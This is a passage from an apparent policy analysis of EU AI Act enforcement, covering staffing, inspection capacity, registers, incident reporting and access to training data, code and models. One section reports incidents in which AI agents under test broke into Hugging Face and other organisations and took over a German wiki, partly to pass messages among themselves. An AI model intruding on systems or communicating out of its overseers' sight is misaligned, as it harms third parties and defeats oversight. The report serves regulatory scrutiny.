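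Journalists usually count the staff of the safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 for the evaluation unit at the end of July. The latest figure, about 40, comes from a late September New York Times article that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The difference is small enough that it could come from different dates or ways of counting.

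McNeil (2026) reported on 31 July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the AI Office was taking on 38 more people to monitor AI companies. The safety unit would have roughly doubled if they had all joined it. The New York Times still found about 40 people there two months later, so the new staff had either gone to other units or not yet started.

The safety unit's headcount does not show how many people are available for market surveillance, because the unit deals with the most advanced general-purpose models and risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The AI Office's newer task of supervising AI systems needs people who can examine a recruitment tool or a shopping assistant. For this task, MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports 53 additional posts, also only planned, for centralised enforcement and a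 sandbox.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office formally asked developers of general-purpose models for information for the first time, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Critics mostly want a bigger office. In his earlier article, Voss asked for more than 200 people to work on the AI rules. In autumn 2026, after agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the company Hugging Face, he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field. According to Uuk, the New York Times article blamed limits on staff and budget for hampering the Act. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to go from 36 people to 160 by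 2030. It concludes that enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints. That seems right for the near future, but the figure of 36 is a poor basis for the conclusion because it leaves out the rest of the AI Office and every national authority, and for most Czech companies the relevant authority is a national one.

### Pay and recruitment

More posts would help only if the authorities could fill them. Transformer found AI Office vacancies offering lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, said these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily receive packages worth over a million dollars.

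Hiring is difficult for reasons besides pay. It takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that there are very few European AI specialists and that many of them prefer the United States, or cities such as London and Paris, to Brussels. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until the end of July 2026.

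The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical. It can pay above normal civil-service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025, although the AI Office had recruited from the institute and Google. The comparison has limits because the institute has no law to enforce and its staff can spend all their time on research and testing.

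National authorities face a milder version of the same problem. The German bill estimates that a top-grade official costs the state €67.60 an hour, or about €108,000 a year, and the official's salary is lower than that. The government expects a shortage of AI specialists and used this as an argument for concentrating supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur, because separate authorities would have competed for the same few people. But a good statistician and an experienced software engineer could do most of the work of inspecting CV screeners, and an authority doing that work does not need the people who build frontier models. A secure public job may be attractive enough for statisticians and software engineers.

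### How many checks a team can make

A calculation with assumed figures illustrates what a team of realistic size could do. Suppose an authority has 20 technical staff who each work 200 days a year, or 4,000 days in total. A document check, in which an expert reads the technical documentation and the provider's own test results, takes 10 days. A full technical test, including access to the system, test data, analysis and a report that would stand up in court, takes 100 days. The team could therefore complete 400 document checks or 40 full tests a year.

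If the authority splits its time equally between document checks and full tests, it can carry out 200 checks and 20 tests. Each additional test means ten fewer document checks.

In practice, the authority cannot freely choose the split between document checks and full tests, because a document check that raises concerns creates a need for a test. If a share *p* of document checks leads to a full test, each check takes 10 + 100*p* days on average, including any follow-up test, and the authority can make 4,000 / (10 + 100*p*) checks a year.

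| Share of document checks that lead to a full test | Document checks a year | Full tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 |
| 5% | 267 | 13 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 20% | 133 | 27 |
| 50% | 67 | 33 |

The authority checks fewer systems when more of the files look suspicious. If half do, it checks 67 systems a year instead of 400. Managers would then be tempted to close doubtful cases after reviewing only the documents, or to accept a promise from the provider.

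The result also depends heavily on how long a test takes. If a test takes 200 days and 10% of checks lead to one, the authority can complete 133 checks and 13 tests. Court cases also use staff time from the same 4,000 days. The German government expects AI tools to make officials more efficient in the medium term. If such tools halved the time for a document check to five days, and a test took 100 days, the same team could complete 267 checks and 27 tests.

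The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's default authority, has budgeted 28,480 hours for market surveillance, or 3,560 days, which is close to the amount in the illustration. If half those days went to document checks and half to full tests, they would cover 178 checks and about 18 tests, before subtracting the time of lawyers and support staff.

Whether this is enough depends on how many systems the authority oversees. If it oversees 1,000 high-risk systems, 200 document checks a year would cover each system once every five years, and 20 full tests a year would cover each once every 50 years. The CV screener changes every few weeks, so its provider would have replaced the version the authority checked long before the next check.

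Ordinary product surveillance involves many more checks. At the EU average for 2024, a country the size of Germany would check about 8,500 products a year. Many of those checks are much quicker than reading an AI provider's file, since an inspector can see in minutes that a kettle lacks its CE marking or has the wrong plug. An AI authority will examine far fewer systems, so which ones it chooses matters more.

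### Borrowing experts and recovering costs

An authority with too few specialists can use outside experts. At EU level, the main source is the scientific panel, made up of 60 independent AI experts, which first met in summer 2026. Under Article 69, member states can call on these experts for help with enforcement and may have to pay fees for their work. The Commission sets the fees by implementing act and must take into account the need for all member states to have effective access to the experts. Germany's bill expressly allows its authorities to use the panel.

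The panel will not add much capacity. Article 68 mainly assigns it work on general-purpose models, such as warning the AI Office of systemic risks and helping to develop evaluation methods, and the 27 member states share its remaining time. If each expert gave national authorities ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 days, enough for six full tests across the EU at the rate assumed above. The experts are more useful for hard questions within a case, such as whether a provider's bias test measures the right thing. The Act provides separate EU support structures for the testing itself.

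In Germany, product and state authorities can ask the Bundesnetzagentur's coordination centre for help. It is budgeted 6,400 working hours, or 800 days, a year. If each of the 16 states asked for help with one case, the centre could spend 50 days on each, half the time a full test takes, and would have no time for anything else. The government accepts that the centre will have to hire outside experts, at least until it has built up its own skills, because its staff often have broad knowledge but lack depth in particular areas of AI.

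Using another agency's experts can also compromise an authority's independence. The Bundesnetzagentur may consult an algorithm assessment unit with eight planned posts at ZITiS, the federal office that develops technology for the security agencies. The unit will have powerful workstations and specialised analysis software, and it knows how the security agencies use AI. But if the independent chamber relied on the unit to assess face recognition for the federal police, the chamber would be getting technical advice from an office whose customers include the police.

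Authorities can also share the work. If five of them split a 100-day test of a CV screener equally, each spends 20 days on it, plus time for coordination. Article 74(11) provides a formal route for joint investigations, but only for serious cross-border risks. Under Article 11 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, authorities must also presume that a product is non-compliant once an authority in another state has decided so, unless their own investigation shows otherwise. One well-staffed authority could therefore save the others a good deal of work, but the presumption could also tempt authorities to wait for another to investigate first.

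All these routes must satisfy Article 70(3), which requires staff to be "permanently available". A state can supplement its permanent staff with outside experts, but an authority with no staff who understand machine learning would not meet the requirement, however good its consultants were. It would also struggle to brief the consultants or to notice a weak report.

Under Article 15 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, member states can also authorise their authorities to reclaim the full cost of their work on non-compliant products, including testing, from the company responsible. At the German rate for a top-grade official, 100 days of work cost about €54,000. That is a lot of money for a start-up but very little for a large model developer.

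Cost recovery has two weaknesses as a source of funds. First, the authority has to pay for the test upfront and gets the money back only if it finds a breach, so taxpayers still pay for tests of compliant systems. Second, the authority may not keep the money it recovers. In the earlier German draft, the two ministries noted that fees would go into the federal budget and that the Bundesnetzagentur could not use them for its staff or equipment. Under such a rule, recovering more money would not give an authority more testing days the next year.

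BaFin, by contrast, is funded by levies and fees on the firms it supervises, and under the bill these would also cover its AI costs. A levy pays for checks whether or not they find a breach. Levies suit BaFin because banks and insurers need a licence, so it knows whom to charge. The Bundesnetzagentur has no such list of everyone who sells AI in Germany, and the EU database will cover only part of the market.

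## How authorities find AI systems to investigate

An authority that can fully test about 20 systems a year has to pick them carefully. For ordinary products, it relies on complaints, accident reports, customs checks and samples from shops. Some of these sources work poorly for software delivered online, so the AI Act adds a database of high-risk systems, monitoring by providers after sale, and reports of serious incidents. Most of this extra information comes from the providers.

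### How inspectors find ordinary products

The EU Product Compliance Network's *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a guide by national officials for their colleagues, describes both planned and reactive checks. For a planned check, the authority first surveys the market to learn which companies sell a type of product, how much they sell and through which channels. It then chooses what to inspect by risk, or sometimes at random if it knows little about a new product. Reactive checks follow an accident, a consumer complaint, a press report or a tip from another authority such as the police.

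Suppose several buyers complain that a kettle overheats. The inspector looks up the model in ICSMS, the database where authorities record their in-depth checks, and in Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. If no authority in another country has examined the kettle, the inspector obtains one, usually without warning the manufacturer, because the manufacturer might otherwise supply an unusually good unit. One kettle is enough to reveal a design fault, because every unit of the model shares it.

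Customs officers can hold the next shipment of kettles at the port, which costs less than tracing them through the shops. Authorities in several countries can also run a joint campaign on one type of product, and the Commission funds some of these campaigns.

A CV screener that employers use online never passes through customs. An inspector could buy a subscription, but one account does not represent the whole product the way one kettle represents its model, because the provider may guess who is behind the account and other customers may use different settings. An entry on the screener in ICSMS, the EU's market surveillance database, would soon be out of date because the software is updated frequently. Customs checks are still useful for AI in toys or medical devices, although the manufacturer can update these after import.

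### The EU database

Before selling most Annex III systems, providers must register themselves and the system in an EU database under Article 49 of the AI Act. The Commission runs the database under Article 71. Each entry includes the system's purpose, the countries where it is on sale and a short description of its data and logic. The public can read most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control are in a restricted section. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. The registration duty does not cover AI in Annex I products.

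The database could save an authority from having to survey the market itself. An inspector could list every registered recruitment system on sale in the country and see who is responsible for each. But only public bodies have to register that they use a high-risk system. The inspector would not learn which private employers use a given system or how many applicants it ranks each year.

A provider that ignores the Act will probably not register, so the database will mostly list companies that are trying to comply. An authority would have to compare the entries with advertisements, trade fairs and job portals to find the others. Older systems covered by the relief for unchanged designs can also be lawfully absent from the database.

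The same database will hold a register of Annex III systems that their providers consider not high-risk under Article 6(3). The Commission had proposed abolishing this register, but the European Parliament and Council kept it and shortened the entries. Recital 22 of the 2026 amendment calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance" and says the entries were shortened to lower companies' costs. Authorities can still ask for the provider's written assessment that a system is not high-risk.

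The register of Annex III systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules may be more useful to inspectors than the main one. Scoring applicants is profiling, which rules out the exemption, so an entry for a CV-scoring tool would be a reason to investigate. Such cases are harder to recognise because the entries are shorter than in the main register, and an inspector may have to request the full assessment to find out what a system does. A provider that thinks its product falls outside Annex III does not have to register it.

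### Monitoring by the provider

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and check that it still meets the requirements. Deployers watch the system in operation and pass on what they find to the provider. The provider sets out its method in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

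The provider keeps this data, and inspectors see it only on request. However, the provider must contact the authority on its own initiative if it learns that the system presents a risk or if a serious incident occurs.

The provider also decides what to measure. The CV screener's provider could track server errors and customer satisfaction without ever comparing the scores of men and women. A binding template from the Commission could have required such comparisons, but the amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The reason given in Recital 41 is that providers should be able to fit monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility makes sense for a law that covers both exam marking and border control, but two providers of CV screeners could follow their plans and still produce figures that an inspector cannot compare.

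### Serious incident reports

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm, in the wording of Article 3(49) that DLA Piper (2025) quotes. They are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must do so as soon as it has established a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits:

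| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authority. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which gives it time to read the report and ask questions but is far too short for a full technical test.

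If a system is under the AI Office's supervision, the provider reports to the AI Office instead, which forwards the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If a large developer with a representative in Ireland sold a CV screener that discriminated in Portugal, the AI Office would therefore inform the Irish authority, but the new Article 75(1a) does not require it to inform the Portuguese one.

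The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft's examples of a malfunction include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A malfunction is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms.

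For fundamental rights, the Commission's draft guidance sets a higher reporting threshold than the wording of the Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that a provider would have to report only infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, such as discriminatory recruitment AI. This protects small authorities from thousands of reports about single decisions, but it also means that a provider would not have to report one unfairly rejected applicant. Somebody has to notice a pattern first, and the 15-day reporting period starts only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. A provider that never compares scores by sex may never become aware of the pattern.

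Companies have criticised the definition as vague, according to DLA Piper, and *AI Act Incident Notification*, an article on the procedure, suggests that not everyone will judge "serious" in the same way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its duties have no practical effect before December 2027, and there are no filing figures yet. Manufacturers of medical devices have had a similar duty for much longer.

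### Complaints

Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a trade union or a rival company can complain. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply and gives the complainant no right to a decision. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, complainants can go to court if the authority does not update them within three months.

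The Commission has opened three channels of its own, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The first takes public complaints about systems the AI Office supervises. The second lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain about the model's provider. The third lets people who work with AI providers report breaches confidentially. The AI Office may use its powers on the basis of a public complaint even before it opens a formal investigation.

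Insiders could be especially valuable sources. An engineer at the CV screener's provider may know that an internal test found a gap between men and women, which no applicant could discover. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

From December 2027, employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, applicants significantly affected by such a decision can also ask the employer to explain the system's role in it. These rights give people a reason to complain, but only about their own case. An applicant who learns that the system gave her a low score for work experience still does not know how it scored a man with the same experience.

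She might instead go to an equality body, which handles discrimination. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies can obtain documents on an AI system through the market surveillance authority, and the two must exchange information where this is needed for effective supervision. A complaint about unfair hiring could therefore lead to a product investigation, provided the equality body suspects that software was involved.

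### Why harm can stay hidden

The applicants' difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose the CV screener shortlists 12% of men and 9% of women, although they are equally qualified. An employer with 100 applicants of each sex would see 12 men and 9 women. If the screener treated both sexes alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about half the time, so the employer has no particular reason to worry.

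With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the shortlist would contain 120 men and 90 women. Chance alone would produce such a gap only about three times in a hundred. The error becomes visible only when someone combines enough decisions, and most employers do not hire on this scale. The provider could combine the results of all its customers, but it may be reluctant to do so because it would have to report and repair any fault it found.

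The data may also be missing. Employers often do not record applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. The new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It does not require deployers to do so, so an employer can choose not to use this information to look for bias.

*Good Practice for Market Surveillance* recommends planned checks when the effects of a breach are not immediately identifiable, as with chemicals that damage health slowly. The same advice fits AI systems that rank people. An authority that mainly followed complaints would hear about chatbots and deepfakes, which people notice, but much less about biased rankings. It could set aside some tests for systems nobody has complained about.

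### How detection affects deterrence

A provider that cares only about money will compare the cost of complying with the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the fine for failing to report a serious incident can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to most other duties of high-risk providers.

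If the chance of detection is 2%, the expected penalty from a €15 million fine is €300,000. A provider that would have to spend €500,000 on new data and retraining to remove a bias would save money by leaving it in. Complying becomes cheaper once the chance of detection exceeds 3.3%, which is €500,000 divided by €15 million.

If an authority oversees 1,000 high-risk systems and tests 20 of them at random each year, a particular system has a 2% chance of being tested in any one year. Over five years, the chance that the authority tests it at least once rises to almost 10%, though a test can miss a fault.

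Better information helps an authority test more of the systems that break the rules without extra staff. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 systems break the rules. Twenty random tests would reach two of them on average. If the authority used complaints, reports and register entries to choose which systems to test, and half of those it chose broke the rules, it would reach ten. Each rule-breaking system would then have a 10% chance of being tested, and the expected fine would be €1.5 million if the test found the fault.

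The sums are much smaller for a start-up, because small companies face the lower of the two ceilings. With a turnover of €5 million, the maximum fine is €150,000, and a 2% chance of receiving it has an expected cost of €3,000. A start-up may therefore worry more about orders to withdraw a system, lost customers and civil claims than about the fine.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this incentive. A vendor decides how open its system is to audit and how much effort to put into reducing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can penalise the vendor only if evidence emerges. In the model, the vendor opens its system to audit only as far as buyers require, because more openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely.

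In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the system causes harm with a probability of 60% if the vendor does nothing. When customers find it hard to switch vendors and there are no independent audits, the vendor reduces this to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero. Burnat and Davidson assumed the inputs, so the example supports the direction of the effects but not their size.

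In the model, incident reporting reduces harm because it gives the regulator evidence that the vendor does not control. Article 73 only partly meets that condition, because the provider investigates the incident and writes the report. Reporting a fault also makes its detection almost certain, which gives the provider a reason not to look too closely. The Commission has tried to reduce providers' fear of reporting in its separate template for general-purpose models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

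### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case falls under the rules for general-purpose models, which are enforced by the AI Office rather than by national market surveillance authorities. It was still an early test of whether regulators hear about serious AI incidents in time.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and alerted the authorities before anyone had identified the models as OpenAI's, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. It went public on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its role five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Rejected job applicants have no records to search in the way a technology company can search its own servers for an intruder.

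The Commission seems to have known about incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before they became public. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unattributed online report, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed it beforehand. Anthropic's model had attacked three organisations during tests. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, also write that OpenAI informed the AI Office. Parliament may have found out later. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI there, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", as quoted in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

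Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters points out that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and ties Article 55 to market access. Bastians and Herbosch consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The agents used an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The use of Sol probably strengthens the case for a duty to report. An incident involving only unreleased models would be easier to keep from regulators.

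The AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. In October, three months after the break-in, the Commission was still asking whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the replies and might open formal proceedings that month or in January.

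In another case, outside researchers noticed the problem before the provider or the regulator did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in spring 2026 and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and later filed a report, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

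The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki takeover caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

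## Getting access to documents, data, models and source code

An authority that suspects that the CV screener marks women down needs evidence, and the company that built the system holds most of it. It can ask for documents, then for data and, as a last resort, for source code. It is less clear whether the authority can demand the trained model, which ranks the applicants.

### General powers over products

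Authorities get their basic powers from Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends to AI systems of every class. The European Parliament and Council require member states to give their authorities at least these means of investigation:

- demanding documents, technical specifications and data on a product's compliance and technical aspects, including access to embedded software where the assessment requires it
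- demanding information on the supply chain, the quantities on the market and other models with the same technical characteristics
- finding out who owns a website
- inspecting without notice and entering business premises
- acquiring samples, if necessary under a cover identity, and reverse-engineering them, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works

Legislators had physical goods in mind, but most of these powers also work for software. If the screener's provider licenses its model to vendors that sell it under their own brands, the authority can ask for a list of those vendors and extend its case. The power to trace a website's owner is useful against anonymous services, such as those that generate intimate images of people without their consent. An inspector can use a cover identity to open an account as a small employer and upload invented CVs.

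Reverse engineering is less useful for a CV screener sold by subscription, because the subscriber never receives the program. A talking toy may contain its own software, which a laboratory can try to extract.

National law must confer the powers in Article 14(4) before an inspector can use them. A member state may let the authority act by itself, make it work through another public body, or require a court's approval. An unannounced visit could therefore need a judge's permission in one country but not in another. In every member state, the authority must act in proportion to the actual or potential harm.

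Authorities may use any document, statement or intelligence as evidence, whatever its format, so an engineer's copy of an internal bias test would count. An authority in one member state can also use evidence gathered by an authority in another without further formalities.

Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets authorities carry out inspections and acquire samples remotely. This is practical when a company's staff work from home and its model runs in a rented data centre. But the provider largely controls what a remote inspector sees, whereas an inspector in the office can ask an engineer to open a folder that nobody has prepared.

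### What is in the technical documentation

Most cases will start with the technical documentation, because it is the cheapest evidence to obtain. Annex IV of the AI Act requires it to cover:

- the system's purpose, version, user interface and instructions
- the development process, including components from other companies, the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise
- the origin of the data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
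- the tests, with their metrics, logs and signed reports, including any potentially discriminatory effects
- the system's limits, including its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom employers will use it
- human oversight and cybersecurity measures
- the risk management system, changes since launch and the plan for monitoring after sale
- the standards applied and a copy of the declaration of conformity

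The design choices may be the most revealing part of the CV screener's file. A model trained to predict which applicants past recruiters would have invited to an interview would learn the recruiters' prejudices along with their preferences. An inspector could see that risk from the file, without running the system. If the file gave one accuracy figure for all applicants and none for women or older people, that omission would itself be a breach.

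The provider wrote the file, however, and it may describe a version employers no longer use. A complete file can still contain a poorly designed bias test. Small companies may submit simplified documentation, which leaves the inspector with less to compare.

### Training data and source code

For high-risk systems, Article 74(12) goes further than the general powers. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute requires providers to give authorities "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for the authorities' tasks. The model learns from the training data. The provider uses the validation data to adjust the model and choose between versions, and keeps the testing data aside for a final check.

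Authorities can get this access through an application programming interface (API), a connection through which one program exchanges data with another. The article allows them to use the API to reach the documentation and data, but does not give them a right to send queries to the model. An authority that wants to query the screener itself has to rely on its general powers or buy an account.

Under Article 74(13), market surveillance authorities can access the source code of a high-risk system only on a reasoned request and under two conditions. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. An inspector therefore cannot start with the code, even if reading it would answer the question quickly.

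For the CV screener, each kind of material answers a different question:

| Material | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | What the provider intended, tested and knew | Whether the running system matches the file |
| Training data | Few women among past hires, or labels that copy biased decisions | What the model learned from them |
| Validation and testing data | Whether the provider's tests included enough women or older applicants | How the system treats applicants unlike those in the tests |
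| Source code | Fixed rules, such as a filter that removes anyone with a two-year career gap | Criteria that the model learned in training |
| Logs | Which version ranked which applicants, and when | Why an applicant received a low score |
| Trained model | How scores respond to any change in a CV, and which internal calculations produce them | Whether an employer followed the ranking |

An authority can learn less from the source code of a machine learning system than from that of ordinary software. In a payroll program, the code contains the rules for calculating wages. The CV screener's code mainly describes how to prepare the data, train the model and run it. The criteria for ranking applicants are in the model's parameters, often millions of numbers that the training process sets. An authority could read every line of code without learning how much a gap for parental leave lowers an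 applicant's ranking.

Articles 74(12) and 74(13) cover only high-risk systems, so authorities cannot use them to examine the CV screener before December 2027. They also will not apply to an ordinary chatbot that hides that it is a machine, or to most systems that are banned outright. In those cases, authorities have to rely on Article 14(4). The Act therefore gives inspectors more explicit rights to examine a lawful recruitment tool than a prohibited social-scoring system.

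### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An examiner with black-box access can send inputs to a system and see the outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as raw scores or the features the system extracts from each CV. White-box access lets the examiner inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations.

Black-box access is enough for a simple model. If a CV screener added up 20 weighted features, an inspector could work out all the weights and the starting score from 21 well-chosen queries. But in a modern ranking model, the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Even if a CV had only 30 yes-or-no features, there would be about a billion possible CVs, and testing them all at ten queries a second would take more than three years. An inspector can test only a small share of them and may miss the combination that causes the harm.

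With grey-box access, the inspector can find out where in the system a gap between men's and women's results arises. Suppose the screener gives separate scores for skills and career continuity before combining them. If men and women score equally well on skills but not on continuity, the inspector knows to examine the continuity score. An employer who sees only the final ranking could not find this out.

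White-box access makes the search more efficient. An examiner can calculate which small changes to a CV would move its score most, instead of guessing. They can also check whether the model combines hobbies, job titles and school names into a proxy for sex. Finding such a proxy does not prove that the model uses it to rank people, so the examiner would still have to alter it and see whether the scores change. They could also retrain a copy of the model without a suspicious feature.

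How much access an authority needs depends on what it is trying to find out. Black-box access is often enough to show that a CV screener gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, provided the authority can submit enough test CVs. Finding the cause, or a fault that appears only in rare cases, may require access to the model itself. The authority may not need its own copy, because the provider could run the authority's analysis on its own servers while an official supervises.

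### Whether an authority can demand the trained model

Annex VII lets a notified body examine the trained model and its parameters as a last resort. Article 74(13), the equivalent rule for market surveillance authorities, covers only source code.

The difference arose in the negotiations on the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal gave both notified bodies and authorities access to source code. The European Parliament wanted to give them access to trained models and parameters instead. The final law follows Parliament's wording in Annex VII but keeps access to source code, with additional conditions, in Article 74.

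A provider could argue from this that the legislators considered giving authorities access to models and decided against it. It could also point to Article 75a(6), added by the 2026 amendment, which lets the AI Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them "in addition to" the powers of an ordinary market surveillance authority. If every authority already had this power, the addition would have been unnecessary.

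An authority would rely on Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which covers data on the technical aspects of a product "in any form or format" and so includes a model's parameters. Article 74(12) of the AI Act also leaves the authority's general powers intact. The provider might reply that Article 14(4)'s reference to "embedded software" was meant for programs inside devices, and that Article 2 of the Market Surveillance Regulation gives priority to more specific rules with the same objective.

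If the provider's reading were right, a private notified body could see more of a system than the public authority that supervises its market. Most Annex III systems never go to a notified body, so no outsider would have a clear right to examine the CV screener's model. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted this.

The authority's reading, that parameters are not source code, also has an odd result. The two conditions in Article 74(13) would not apply to parameters, so an authority could demand the model more easily than the code, although the model may be the more valuable trade secret. A court could avoid both odd results by allowing access to the model only when other evidence has proved insufficient.

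That seems the most likely outcome, but the text gives a provider enough support to make a court case worthwhile, especially if the screener stays on sale while the case is pending. Courts are unlikely to settle the question soon, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Until a court rules, an authority would be wise to document why each milder step failed before it asks for the model. It can also ask the provider to run a specified analysis. Article 21 of the AI Act requires a provider to supply the information needed to demonstrate that its high-risk system complies, so a provider that refused would be in a weak position.

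### When another company built the model

The start-up that built its CV screener on another company's general-purpose model cannot hand over everything. It has its instructions to the model, the data it used for any further training and its test results. The model's developer has the original training data and usually the parameters.

The authority has to ask the start-up first. The European Commission notes that developers of general-purpose models must document certain information and provide it to companies that build on their models or to the competent authorities. Article 25(4) also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access they will give it. The 2026 amendment added breaches of this duty to those that can lead to a fine.

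If this information is not enough, the authority can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3). It must show that it cannot complete its investigation of a high-risk system without information about the model, and that it has made all appropriate efforts to get that information. The AI Office can force the developer to provide the information and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

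Suppose the start-up's screener prefers CVs in the style that men tend to use, and the start-up's additions do not explain it. The authority could ask whether the developer had tested the underlying model for this bias and what the tests showed. It would then know whether the fault came from the start-up or from the underlying model. The start-up remains responsible for its screener either way, but the remedy may differ.

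The AI Office decides what is relevant, so the authority may receive a summary when it wanted the full test report. Thirty days is also short if the AI Office does not yet have the information and the developer is in the United States. Article 75(3) applies the mutual assistance procedure for ordinary products, which lets an authority refuse a request that is poorly substantiated or would substantially impair its own work. The AI Office could probably refuse on the same grounds, and if it is short of staff it might be tempted to cite the impairment of its work.

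### The AI Office's own powers

When the AI Office supervises a system itself, Article 75a gives it all the powers of a national authority. The European Parliament and Council also specified how it must use several of these powers.

The AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. Both can cover training data and source code. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, its answer must be correct and not misleading. A decision is binding, and the AI Office can enforce it with daily penalty payments, though the company can challenge it before the Court of Justice of the EU. A simple request is quicker and less confrontational, but a decision is safer when the AI Office expects resistance, because it is enforceable.

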